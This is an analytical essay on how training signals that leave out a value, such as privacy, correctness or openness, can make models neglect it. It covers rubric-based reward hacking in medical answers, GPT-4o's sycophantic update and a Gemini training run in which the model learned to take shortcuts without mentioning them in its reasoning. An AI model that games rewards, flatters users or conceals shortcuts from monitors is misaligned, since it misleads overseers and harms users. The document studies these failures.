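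A correlation can also mislead when the distribution isn't a bell curve. Suppose that 90% of letters disclose nothing and all have h = 0. Of the 10% that disclose something, nine in ten are clumsy, with h = −1, and one in ten is very persuasive, with h = 3. Letters that disclose something are less helpful on average, so light training makes them rarer. Their share falls to 9.2% at λ = 0.3, but it rises to 21% at λ = 1 and 82% at λ = 2 because the few persuasive ones become much more common. Shapira and colleagues describe the same kind of reversal for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. A developer who checks for leaks only after light training could miss a large increase under stronger training.

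*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) describes a privacy test similar to the flatmate case. In 1,800 prompts, the researchers gave models a piece of personal information, stressed that it was private, and then asked for it. Leaks rose notably after RLHF, and most of the increase came from training on preferences rather than from the supervised fine-tuning before it. The researchers suggest that comparisons about helpfulness made the models more likely to comply with the latest request. This would fit a score that ignores privacy and a starting model in which h and p are negatively correlated, but it would fit a learned negative weight on privacy equally well.

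### A small weight is different from none

A small positive weight on the ignored value changes these results. If the score is h + b·p, the mean of p changes by λ(b + ρ). With ρ = −0.4 and λ = 3, a weight of 0.1 reduces the loss of privacy from 1.2 to 0.9 standard deviations. A weight of 0.4 eliminates the loss by cancelling the correlation, though privacy may deserve a larger weight.

In the recommender example, a weight of 0.1 on diversity and on well-being moves the proxy's optimum to about (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7). True utility there is 15.5, compared with 14.1 when the weight is zero. The weight must reach one seventh for true utility to end up no lower than at the start. Theorem 1 no longer applies once every attribute has some weight, because lowering any attribute then lowers the proxy's value, and the robot stops when that loss exceeds the gain.

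Including every value does not guarantee a good outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which its objective can still be catastrophic. The weights and the way they combine also have to be roughly right.

### Medical answers that satisfied the rubric

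All these calculations assume that the true utility is known, but nobody knows it for a chatbot's answers. The closest real test compares two judgements of the same answers, one that follows the training objective and one that doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with rubrics in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts from RubricHub, a dataset with a separate rubric for each prompt, written by language models. During training, another model, the verifier, classified each criterion as met or unmet by the answer. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. In the most informative run, the verifier was GPT-OSS-120B, whose verdicts matched those of a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of criteria.

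The same panel then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
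| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a certain style, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of something bad, such as a false statement or an invented detail, had 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong, bloated or beside the point.

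During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids something" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was for disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges rated the trained model's answers as slightly less safe. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

Longer answers contain more claims, and therefore more false ones. When Mahmoud and colleagues followed individual prompts through training, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to have more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of false claims (−0.01). These answers made more claims, but the claims don't seem to have been less reliable. This affects how to read the table, because the judges' instructions tied the correctness score to the number of errors, with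 five or more false claims earning the lowest rating. A long answer therefore gets a worse score than a short one with the same error rate.

The judges also had a rubric of sorts, since their instructions named the five qualities in the table. The finding is thus that judges who consider those five qualities mostly disagree with judges who consider the training criteria. This is still serious for a medical chatbot, because a patient who asks about a cough may want a complete answer, but probably not one nearly three times as long with more mistakes.

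The rubrics gave correctness some weight, though for a particular prompt that weight may have been large or zero. In terms of the privacy example, the rubrics are closer to a score with b = 0.1 than to one with b = 0.

### Errors in checking and gaps in the rubric

A reward can also fail because the verifier makes mistakes, even if the rubric omits nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this separately by calculating, every 25 training steps, the share of newly credited criteria for which all three panel judges rejected the credit. With a weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, so the model was increasingly learning to satisfy the verifier instead of the rubric. A common verifier mistake was to give full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

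Switching to the stronger verifier reduced the decline in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science. Much of the damage in the weak-verifier runs therefore came from checking errors rather than missing criteria. But checking errors are unlikely to explain the reversal in the strong-verifier run, because the panel judges agreed that the trained model satisfied the rubric better when they applied it themselves. They preferred the original model only after they put the rubric aside.

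The evidence has three limits. First, all the judges were language models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and scientific experts and found reasonable agreement, but only on whether answers met individual criteria, and the reversal depends on overall preferences. Second, they trained only one model in each setting, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. Third, they didn't rebalance the rubrics to see whether quality recovered, so their explanation rests on correlations, as they acknowledge.

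Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the evaluation on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Overall quality, rated without the rubric, fell by only 0.24 points. They note that weaker effects are consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced criteria, of which 22.5% by weight concern things to avoid. But those criteria weren't used to train the model or produce the rubric-free ratings, so they can't explain the smaller drop. The difference must come from the prompts or from how the model answered them. Its answers grew much less on HealthBench, by a factor of 1.7.

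### Experiments that change the reward

Two later studies make up for some of these limits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports medical runs with two sizes of a newer Qwen model and three random seeds. It measures quality with HealthBench criteria that physicians had agreed on and that the training rewards didn't include. For the smaller model, the score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' held-out criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The reversal occurred with every seed and at both sizes.

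The researchers also measured what the rubric rewards before any training, by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point, which indicates the noise level.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

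No criterion forbade the needless test, so avoiding it clearly had zero weight. The most important advice usually had a criterion, but it was one of about thirty and carried hardly more weight than the noise. An answer that drops the advice and names one more item scores much higher.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. It attributes the problem less to missing criteria than to the weighted sum, which lets a response make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. When the researchers kept every criterion word for word but gave credit only for whole groups of criteria, the held-out score was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the verifier judged the whole list at once, the score was 36.7. How the criteria combine clearly matters, but these changes recovered only about a third to two fifths of the loss, so omissions could matter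 too. The two explanations are compatible, because a model loses little score for failing a criterion in a weighted sum and none for failing one that was omitted.

Length alone doesn't account for the decline. A version trained to write answers 42% shorter scored 27.1, almost as badly as the version that wrote long answers. A stronger Kullback-Leibler penalty restored the held-out score, but only by preventing the model from learning much. The bell-curve calculation predicts this for a penalty that scales down gains and losses together.

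This damage doesn't always occur. The same kind of training lowered the held-out score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why the writing score rose. It may have risen because the qualities the writing rubrics left out tend to accompany the ones they included, which would make ρ positive.

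Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested whether a little weight on the neglected qualities is enough, using the same starting model and medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues. After ordinary rubric training, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model to the original on only 3.1% of test prompts. They then added two general criteria to every rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The win rate rose to 4.3%. Increasing the weight of the existing criteria about things to avoid raised it to 8.5%. On HealthBench prompts, the two general criteria helped more, raising the win rate from 7.1% to 18.5%, but the heavier weights didn't help (6.3%).

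By contrast, a reward that also counted the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct produced a win rate of 68.0% on the original test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues had no such intervention, and the result supports their view that neglecting these qualities helped cause the decline.

The two added criteria did so little because they are outnumbered and all-or-nothing. The rubrics average about 26 criteria per prompt, so if all criteria counted equally, the new ones would have about 7% of the weight. The training method samples 16 answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. If every answer contains some unnecessary sentence, they all fail the new criterion, and it can't distinguish the better answers from the worse. A value with a positive weight in the rubric can therefore have no influence on what the model learns.

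## Documented cases in preference data and deployed models

To blame a model's behaviour on a gap in its labels, we need evidence for three links.

1. Missing label: the training signal did not record the value.
2. Variation: the model could behave better or worse on that value, and its behaviour did differ.
3. Training effect: training on those labels made the behaviour worse or left a fault in place, and labels that recorded the value would have led to something better.

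Each link can hold without the others. For example, a set of arithmetic answers has no privacy labels, but none of the answers could breach anyone's privacy. A chatbot may leak secrets because of what it learned in pretraining, regardless of how annotators labeled its data. The training effect is usually the hardest to show because it requires training a model on different labels and comparing the results.

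Even the controlled experiments are not full cases of indifference learned from missing annotations. The medical rubrics gave correctness some weight, the tests on traditional and survival values had complete labels, and the evidence about norm datasets doesn't concern chatbot behaviour.

### A health score that predicted cost

The clearest full case comes from health care rather than language models. American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Under one widely used algorithm, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrolment, and those above the 55th were referred, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that the algorithm predicted health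 care costs rather than illness.

An algorithm that predicts cost as a stand-in for need will treat people who get too little care as healthier than they are. Sicker people usually cost more, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white people have higher costs than equally sick people from racial minorities because they are more likely to seek treatment.

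Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the error because medical records contain evidence of illness as well as bills. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores. If scores rose in proportion to the number of illnesses, each illness added about a fifth less to a Black patient's score than to a white patient's.

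Two routine checks would have missed this disparity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an accuracy test would have found nothing wrong. A count of who got help might even have been reassuring, since Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the 17.7% to 46.5%.

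Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, so the choice of training label was very probably the main cause.

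Preference datasets rarely allow such a check because they have no independent measure of the neglected value comparable to the chronic conditions. Adding one might not take much work. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* used only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to compare three possible labels (active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs) and find the least biased. A developer could collect privacy ratings for a thousand answers and test a reward model against them. But developers can only make this kind of comparison for values someone has already thought of.

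### Counting values in the text

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to measure which values a language model preference dataset contains. They built a list of seven values from articles in philosophy, ethics and science studies. Five researchers then assigned one value to each of 6,501 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. On 200 items that all five labelled, their agreement was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

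| Value | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 2,403 | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 1,999 | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 619 | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 495 | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 396 | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 386 | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 203 | 3.12% |

The labels mostly describe what a conversation is about. When a user asks where to get a flu vaccination, the item counts as information seeking. When a user asks how to buy a slave and the assistant replies "Are you sure you want to do that?", it counts as justice and rights. A dataset full of practical questions will have few items about rights even if its annotators care a great deal about them. A model trained on these conversations therefore won't necessarily give information twelve times as much weight as rights.

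Allowing only one label per item also hides values that come up alongside others. The flatmate's reference could count as information seeking, since the user has an immediate practical purpose. It could equally count as duty and accountability, which includes confidentiality, or as justice and rights, which includes privacy. Whichever label a researcher picks, the item is not counted under the other two. Values that usually arise within practical requests are therefore probably undercounted, and nobody can work out from the table how many items involve privacy.

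The hand-labelled sample also pools preferred and rejected answers, so it can't show which values the annotators favoured. In a second stage, Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels, ran it on all of HH-RLHF, and reported results for preferred and rejected answers separately. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of each. Information seeking made up 31.71% of preferred answers and 31.82% of rejected ones.

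The method could easily have produced such similar totals even if the annotators preferred some of these values to others. The two entries in an HH-RLHF pair normally share the same conversation and differ only in the assistant's last reply. The classifier read at most 128 tokens of each entry, or roughly 100 words, so if it read from the beginning, it would have missed the last reply in longer conversations. Equal totals can also hide differences within pairs, because the rights-related answer might be chosen in one pair and rejected in the next.

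Obi and colleagues argue that a share as small as 1.76% makes it "virtually impossible" to capture the full range of preferences about justice and rights. That is probably too strong for HH-RLHF. The dataset has about 169,000 pairs, so 1.76% is nearly 3,000, and in the linear model 50 well-chosen pairs were enough to tell a weight of 1 from a weight of 0. The number of pairs matters less than whether the two replies in them treat people's rights differently.

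The argument is more convincing for the other two datasets Obi and colleagues classified. Justice and rights accounted for about 8 of the 19,578 items (0.04%) in OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and about 90 of the 52,002 (0.17%) in Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers. But they looked at only one answer to each question in both datasets, so these counts can't show how often two competing answers differ.

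*Value Imprint* thus gives partial evidence about variation, since a value that seldom comes up has few chances to vary. It doesn't examine what the annotators had to judge, and it doesn't train a chatbot on the data. We could learn much more from a small extension that labels only the last reply in each pair, allows several values per reply, and counts how often the preferred and rejected replies differ in their labels.

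### What the judges could record

A dataset's list of attributes is better evidence of a missing label, because it determines what a judge can record. The table compares two widely used datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and NVIDIA's HelpSteer, with the newer Community Alignment.

| Dataset | Judges | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
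| HelpSteer | Human annotators | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| Community Alignment | Human annotators in five countries | A ranking by personal preference |

None of these has a separate entry for third-party privacy, fairness, the environment or the interests of animals. Two of HelpSteer's attributes, complexity and verbosity, aren't really values, since a longer or more difficult answer may be better or worse. Recording them still lets a developer check whether a high helpfulness rating is partly due to length.

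A value without its own attribute can still affect an overall judgement. Community Alignment has no field for sustainability, yet sustainability strongly affected its annotators' choices. Such a value is more likely to be missed when a developer builds a reward from separate ratings. A weighted sum of correctness, coherence and verbosity ignores privacy, whereas an annotator who ranks whole answers can put one that reveals private information lower. Detailed attributes give a developer better information about the values on the list, but may make the reward less sensitive to values that are not.

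Leaving these values out is a choice. Annotators for BeaverTails, a safety dataset from researchers at Peking University, sorted harmful answers into 14 categories, including privacy violation and animal abuse. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer were meant for general quality instead, so developers who combine the two kinds of data may cover more values than they would with either kind alone.

These lists establish only that labels are missing. Researchers would still have to check whether the answers differ in discretion or fairness, and then add labels for the missing attribute and retrain to see whether the omission affects training.

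It is also hard to say which labels a dataset should include, because researchers rarely state which values they want a model to learn. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 highly cited papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They also found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 91% didn't mention a specific group of people whose values a model should follow.

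These percentages are approximate. Smart and colleagues put the average agreement between their raters at around 85%, but the figures they give for 15 questions average 70%. On whether a paper defines values, raters agreed 75% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The sample is also limited to papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential works, most of them about learning from human feedback. We would expect such papers to rely heavily on preferences.

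Even so, missing labels are harder to notice when a paper follows the general pattern and says that a dataset records "human values" without listing any, because readers have no list to check the dataset against. Smart and colleagues quote a welcome exception, in which OpenAI researchers wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

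### The interests of animals

Animals are a harder case than the flatmate, who could in principle be asked. A developer can recruit annotators from a wider range of people, but animals can't annotate, so their interests enter the data only if people choose to record them.

There is little measured evidence. *Value Imprint* puts human and animal rights in the same category, which contains 203 items, so it classified at most 203 as mainly about animal rights. In one of them, a user argues that hitting a dog is no different from hitting a PlayStation, and the assistant replies that hurting dogs is illegal and gives other objections. Some items about caring for animals may instead be under empathy and helpfulness, because that category's definition also mentions animals. Obi and colleagues don't give separate figures for animals, so even an audit designed to find neglected values doesn't show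 how often concern for animals appears.

A label for animal abuse would catch a user who wants to hurt a dog, but it would miss ordinary advice about cooking, farming or pests, through which a chatbot probably affects many more animals without anyone intending cruelty. If a user asks how to get rid of mice, one answer might recommend glue traps, which kill slowly, and another might recommend snap traps and sealing the holes. An annotator choosing the more helpful answer may think only about price and effectiveness.

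Researchers could write pairs of answers that are equally effective for the user but differ in how much animals suffer, then ask one group of annotators which is more helpful and another group which is better all things considered. A difference between the groups would show that the question affects which answers annotators prefer. Researchers could then train a model on each group's choices and test both models on problems that weren't in the data, to see whether the difference carries over. Without such results, the claim that preference training makes models indifferent to animals is plausible but has little direct support.

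### Confident answers with hidden mistakes

Sometimes a label covers a value but records it badly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to check 900 texts for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusals of reasonable requests, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. Different workers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

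Hosking and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material had much smaller effects. Four kinds of error, apparently including harmful content and bad grammar, had an estimated effect of zero, but each occurred in less than 1% of the texts. As the researchers recognise, the zeros reflect a lack of examples, and they are not evidence that people don't mind harmful content.

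Measurement error may also explain some of the low weight on factual errors. Workers agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), and noise in a feature pulls its regression weight towards zero. Workers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. When the researchers showed them a text that answered a different prompt, they marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although the mismatch does not affect whether its statements are true.

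A second experiment tested whether style affects how many mistakes people notice. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or hesitantly, and checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. Crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive text than in hesitant text.

The workers also got one comparison backwards. They found more factual errors in hesitant texts than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the hesitant texts were shorter and made fewer claims. This comparison excludes refusals, which the hesitant instructions raised from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their judgements aren't a perfect standard, but a reversal is harder to explain by small differences in strictness.

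Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall rating. This doesn't prove that people reward confidence as such, since good answers may sound more assertive. But a reward model could still learn to rely on confidence, as it could on disclosure in the flatmate case, because confidence is easy to detect and usually accompanies a high rating. Factual errors are hard to detect and often leave the rating unchanged because raters miss them.

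This case is therefore only partly linked to missing labels, because workers could lower a rating for a false statement and sometimes did. The evidence for variation is strong, but the evidence for a training effect was weak in 2023. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same rated quality. But the two models differ in size, developer and data, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, though by a different method. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence for a training effect preliminary.

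Fein and colleagues later found that reward models penalise expressions of doubt, even in wrong answers, so the bias is present in the scores that training maximises. Their finding doesn't show where the bias came from, since annotators may have overlooked the errors, disliked the hedging, or both. Comparing a reward model trained on ordinary ratings with one trained on ratings from people who had checked the facts would help to distinguish these explanations.

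### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a later post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains what it thinks went wrong.

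OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. Suppose that the primary signal gives flattery a weight of −0.3 and user feedback gives it a weight of 0.5. If feedback makes up a share m of the total reward, flattery has a weight of

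−0.3·(1 − m) + 0.5·m = 0.8m − 0.3.

Training mildly discourages flattery at m = 0.3, where the weight is −0.06, and mildly encourages it at m = 0.45, where the weight is 0.06. Only the mixture of signals differs between the two cases.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lack a label for sycophancy. A user who enjoyed an answer cannot record that it was also flattering, and may not have noticed. But the primary signal evidently contained some information about sycophancy, so the value wasn't absent from training as a whole. Sycophancy clearly varied, because people could see the difference between the two versions of the model.

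Training on the thumbs signal probably contributed to the behaviour, but its effect has not been isolated. The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI restored an earlier version to remove it. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. A training run that left out only the thumbs signal would show how much it contributed, but OpenAI doesn't report one in its post.

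The evidence is stronger for a gap in the tests before launch. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the launch process. The tests it did run generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users.

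That trial could hardly have detected the fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. Training and testing shared the same omission, and a model that had learned to earn approval by flattering people would be expected to do well in both.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to favourable numbers, which it now calls the wrong decision. It has since promised to include sycophancy in its launch evaluations and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good. The second change is more general, because a tester who can stop a launch over a vague misgiving might catch a problem for which there is no test.

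### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The value at stake is openness, since developers want to be able to find out if a model takes a shortcut.

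Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

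Anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning alone would have thought it was going well. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary would then greatly exaggerate the decline in openly mentioned shortcuts, perhaps because the model wrote about each one more briefly or in different words.

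Of the language-model cases, this one has the best evidence for a training effect, because Google had a similar run for comparison. In that run, the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, and the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Showing the reasoning to the grader therefore seems to have made the model stop mentioning its shortcuts. The comparison doesn't show that it also made the model take more shortcuts, because the reported result for the second run covers only what the model wrote. Two small runs also can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

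Disclosure already varied at the start, when about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. The link to missing labels is less straightforward. The grader penalised shortcuts it could recognise, and admitting to one made it easier to recognise. Nothing in the reward favoured openness, so the penalty in effect gave openness a negative weight. This is closer to Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that learns to suppress error messages than to a value that training ignored.

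Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Developers who add a label to fill a gap could run into the same problem if the label measures mentions of a fault instead of the fault itself. A penalty on references that contain the word "depression" might teach a chatbot to write that the flatmate "went through a very dark period and needed professional help", which would tell the landlord almost as much.

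## What missing-data theory says about unlabelled values

Statisticians use missing-data theory mostly for surveys and medical studies in which people skip questions or drop out. It also applies to annotation, where it distinguishes between two problems that can look identical in the finished dataset. Annotators may have recorded some kinds of judgement more often than others, or they may have had no way to record a judgement at all.

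### A table with empty cells

We can picture the judgements as a table with a row for each item (an answer, a pair of answers or a described action) and a column for each value dimension. The cell for item i and dimension j holds U_ij, the judgement an annotator would give if asked. The indicator R_ij is 1 if the dataset contains that judgement and 0 if it doesn't. The example below uses three letters and a rating scale from 1 to 10.

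| Letter | Helpfulness | Clarity | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | U = 9, R = 1 | U = 9, R = 1 | U = 3, R = 0 |
| B | U = 6, R = 1 | U = 6, R = 0 | U = 8, R = 0 |
| C | U = 7, R = 1 | U = 8, R = 1 | U = 8, R = 0 |

The developer sees only the five judgements with R = 1. An annotator skipped the question about the clarity of letter B, but nobody could have rated privacy, because the form had no question about it.

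The theory assumes that each U exists whether or not anyone records it. This assumption is safer for a patient's blood pressure than for a moral judgement. Someone who has never thought about the flatmate's privacy may form a view only when asked, and the wording of the question may affect that view. In that case, U is best understood as the answer that a particular question would produce.

### Three kinds of missingness

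In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the reasons data are missing. Statisticians now sort those reasons into three classes. Here φ stands for the unknown parameters of the recording process, and U_obs for the judgements in the dataset.

1. Judgements are missing completely at random (MCAR) if P(R | U, φ) = P(R | φ), so that no judgement affects which cells are empty. A server that loses one form in ten would have this effect. The textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale that ran out of batteries.
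2. They are missing at random (MAR) if P(R | U, φ) = P(R | U_obs, φ). The gaps can depend on what the dataset contains but, given that, not on the missing judgements. A developer might collect privacy ratings mainly for letters that already have high helpfulness ratings.
3. They are missing not at random (MNAR) if the gaps depend on the missing judgements even after we account for everything in the dataset. This happens if annotators mention privacy only when a breach shocks them.

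The text of an item also counts as observed, so a rule such as "ask about privacy whenever the prompt names a third person" leaves judgements missing at random. The term "missing at random" is misleading here because the rule involves no chance.

The terms have also shifted over time. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out that Rubin's paper never mentions MCAR and later authors use MAR for two different conditions. Rubin's condition has to hold only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, while most other authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred.

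### When the recording process can be ignored

Let θ describe the judgements themselves, for example how often letters breach privacy. The probability of everything in the dataset is

L(θ, φ) = Σ f_θ(U) · g_φ(R | U),

where f is the model of the judgements, g is the model of the recording process, and the sum runs over all possible values of the missing judgements. If the judgements are missing at random, g is the same in every term of the sum, so we can take it outside:

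L(θ, φ) = g_φ(R | U_obs) · Σ f_θ(U).

The first factor doesn't contain θ, so the value of θ that best explains the judgements is the same whether or not the analyst models the gaps. Statisticians call such a recording process ignorable. Rubin also requires θ and φ to be "distinct", so that learning about the recording process would reveal nothing about the judgements. He sets stricter conditions for conclusions about how an estimate would vary from sample to sample.

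Some calculations can give wrong answers even when the missing-data process is ignorable. Suppose half of all letters are very helpful, and privacy ratings would average 4 for these and 8 for the rest, or 6 overall. If the developer collects privacy ratings for 90% of the very helpful letters and 10% of the others, the collected ratings average 4.4. An analyst who averages each group separately and then weights the two averages equally, since each group is half of all letters, gets 6.

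MAR is most credible when researchers control which values are recorded. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) studies how to spend a limited budget on human judgements of AI outputs. In its setup, the chance of collecting a judgement depends only on background data and the AI's predictions, all of which the researchers have. This supports MAR for the choice of whom and what to ask. If people can skip a question, whether MAR holds also depends on their reasons for skipping it.

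### Breaches that annotators fail to flag

Suppose 1,000 answers include 50 severe privacy breaches and 150 mild ones. Annotators can flag a breach and say how serious it is. They flag 90% of the severe breaches and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Answers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe breach | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Mild breach | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| No breach | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

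Breaches look rarer and more severe in the file than they are. The recorded breach rate is 6%, but the true rate is 20%, and 75% of recorded breaches are severe, compared with 25% of all breaches. The judgements are missing not at random (MNAR) because the chance of a flag depends on severity, which the file doesn't record for unflagged answers.

How much this matters depends on what the developer cares about. The flags cover 72% of the total harm if a severe breach does ten times the harm of a mild one, but only 42% if it does twice the harm. When people notice the worst cases first, the resulting dataset can be useful for preventing disasters but poor for teaching ordinary discretion.

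### A column that nobody could fill in

When the form never asks about privacy, the privacy judgements are missing completely at random by the definitions above, even though the omission hardly seems random. R is 0 for every answer, however good or bad the answer is, and a constant is independent of everything. The recording process is therefore ignorable.

But ignoring the process doesn't help, because the remaining data contain no privacy judgements. Every possible breach rate fits them equally well.

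Unlabelled values violate positivity, which requires every relevant kind of judgement to have some chance of entering the dataset. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) shows that the full distribution of judgements can be recovered if and only if every possible set of judgements has a positive chance of being fully observed and the data determine that chance. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) explains that missingness at random (MAR) alone isn't enough because, without positivity, there are "no observed counterparts from which to impute the missing values".

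Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish deterministic from stochastic positivity. The first fails when a form never asks a question, and the second can fail when it asks rarely. Suppose a form asks about privacy for one answer in a thousand, chosen at random, and 5% of answers contain a severe breach. A set of 10,000 answers yields about ten privacy judgements, and there is a 60% chance that none of them concerns a severe breach. A million answers yield about 1,000 judgements, about 50 of which concern severe breaches. More data therefore solves the problem when the form asks rarely, but not when it never asks, because no number of answers would then yield a privacy judgement.

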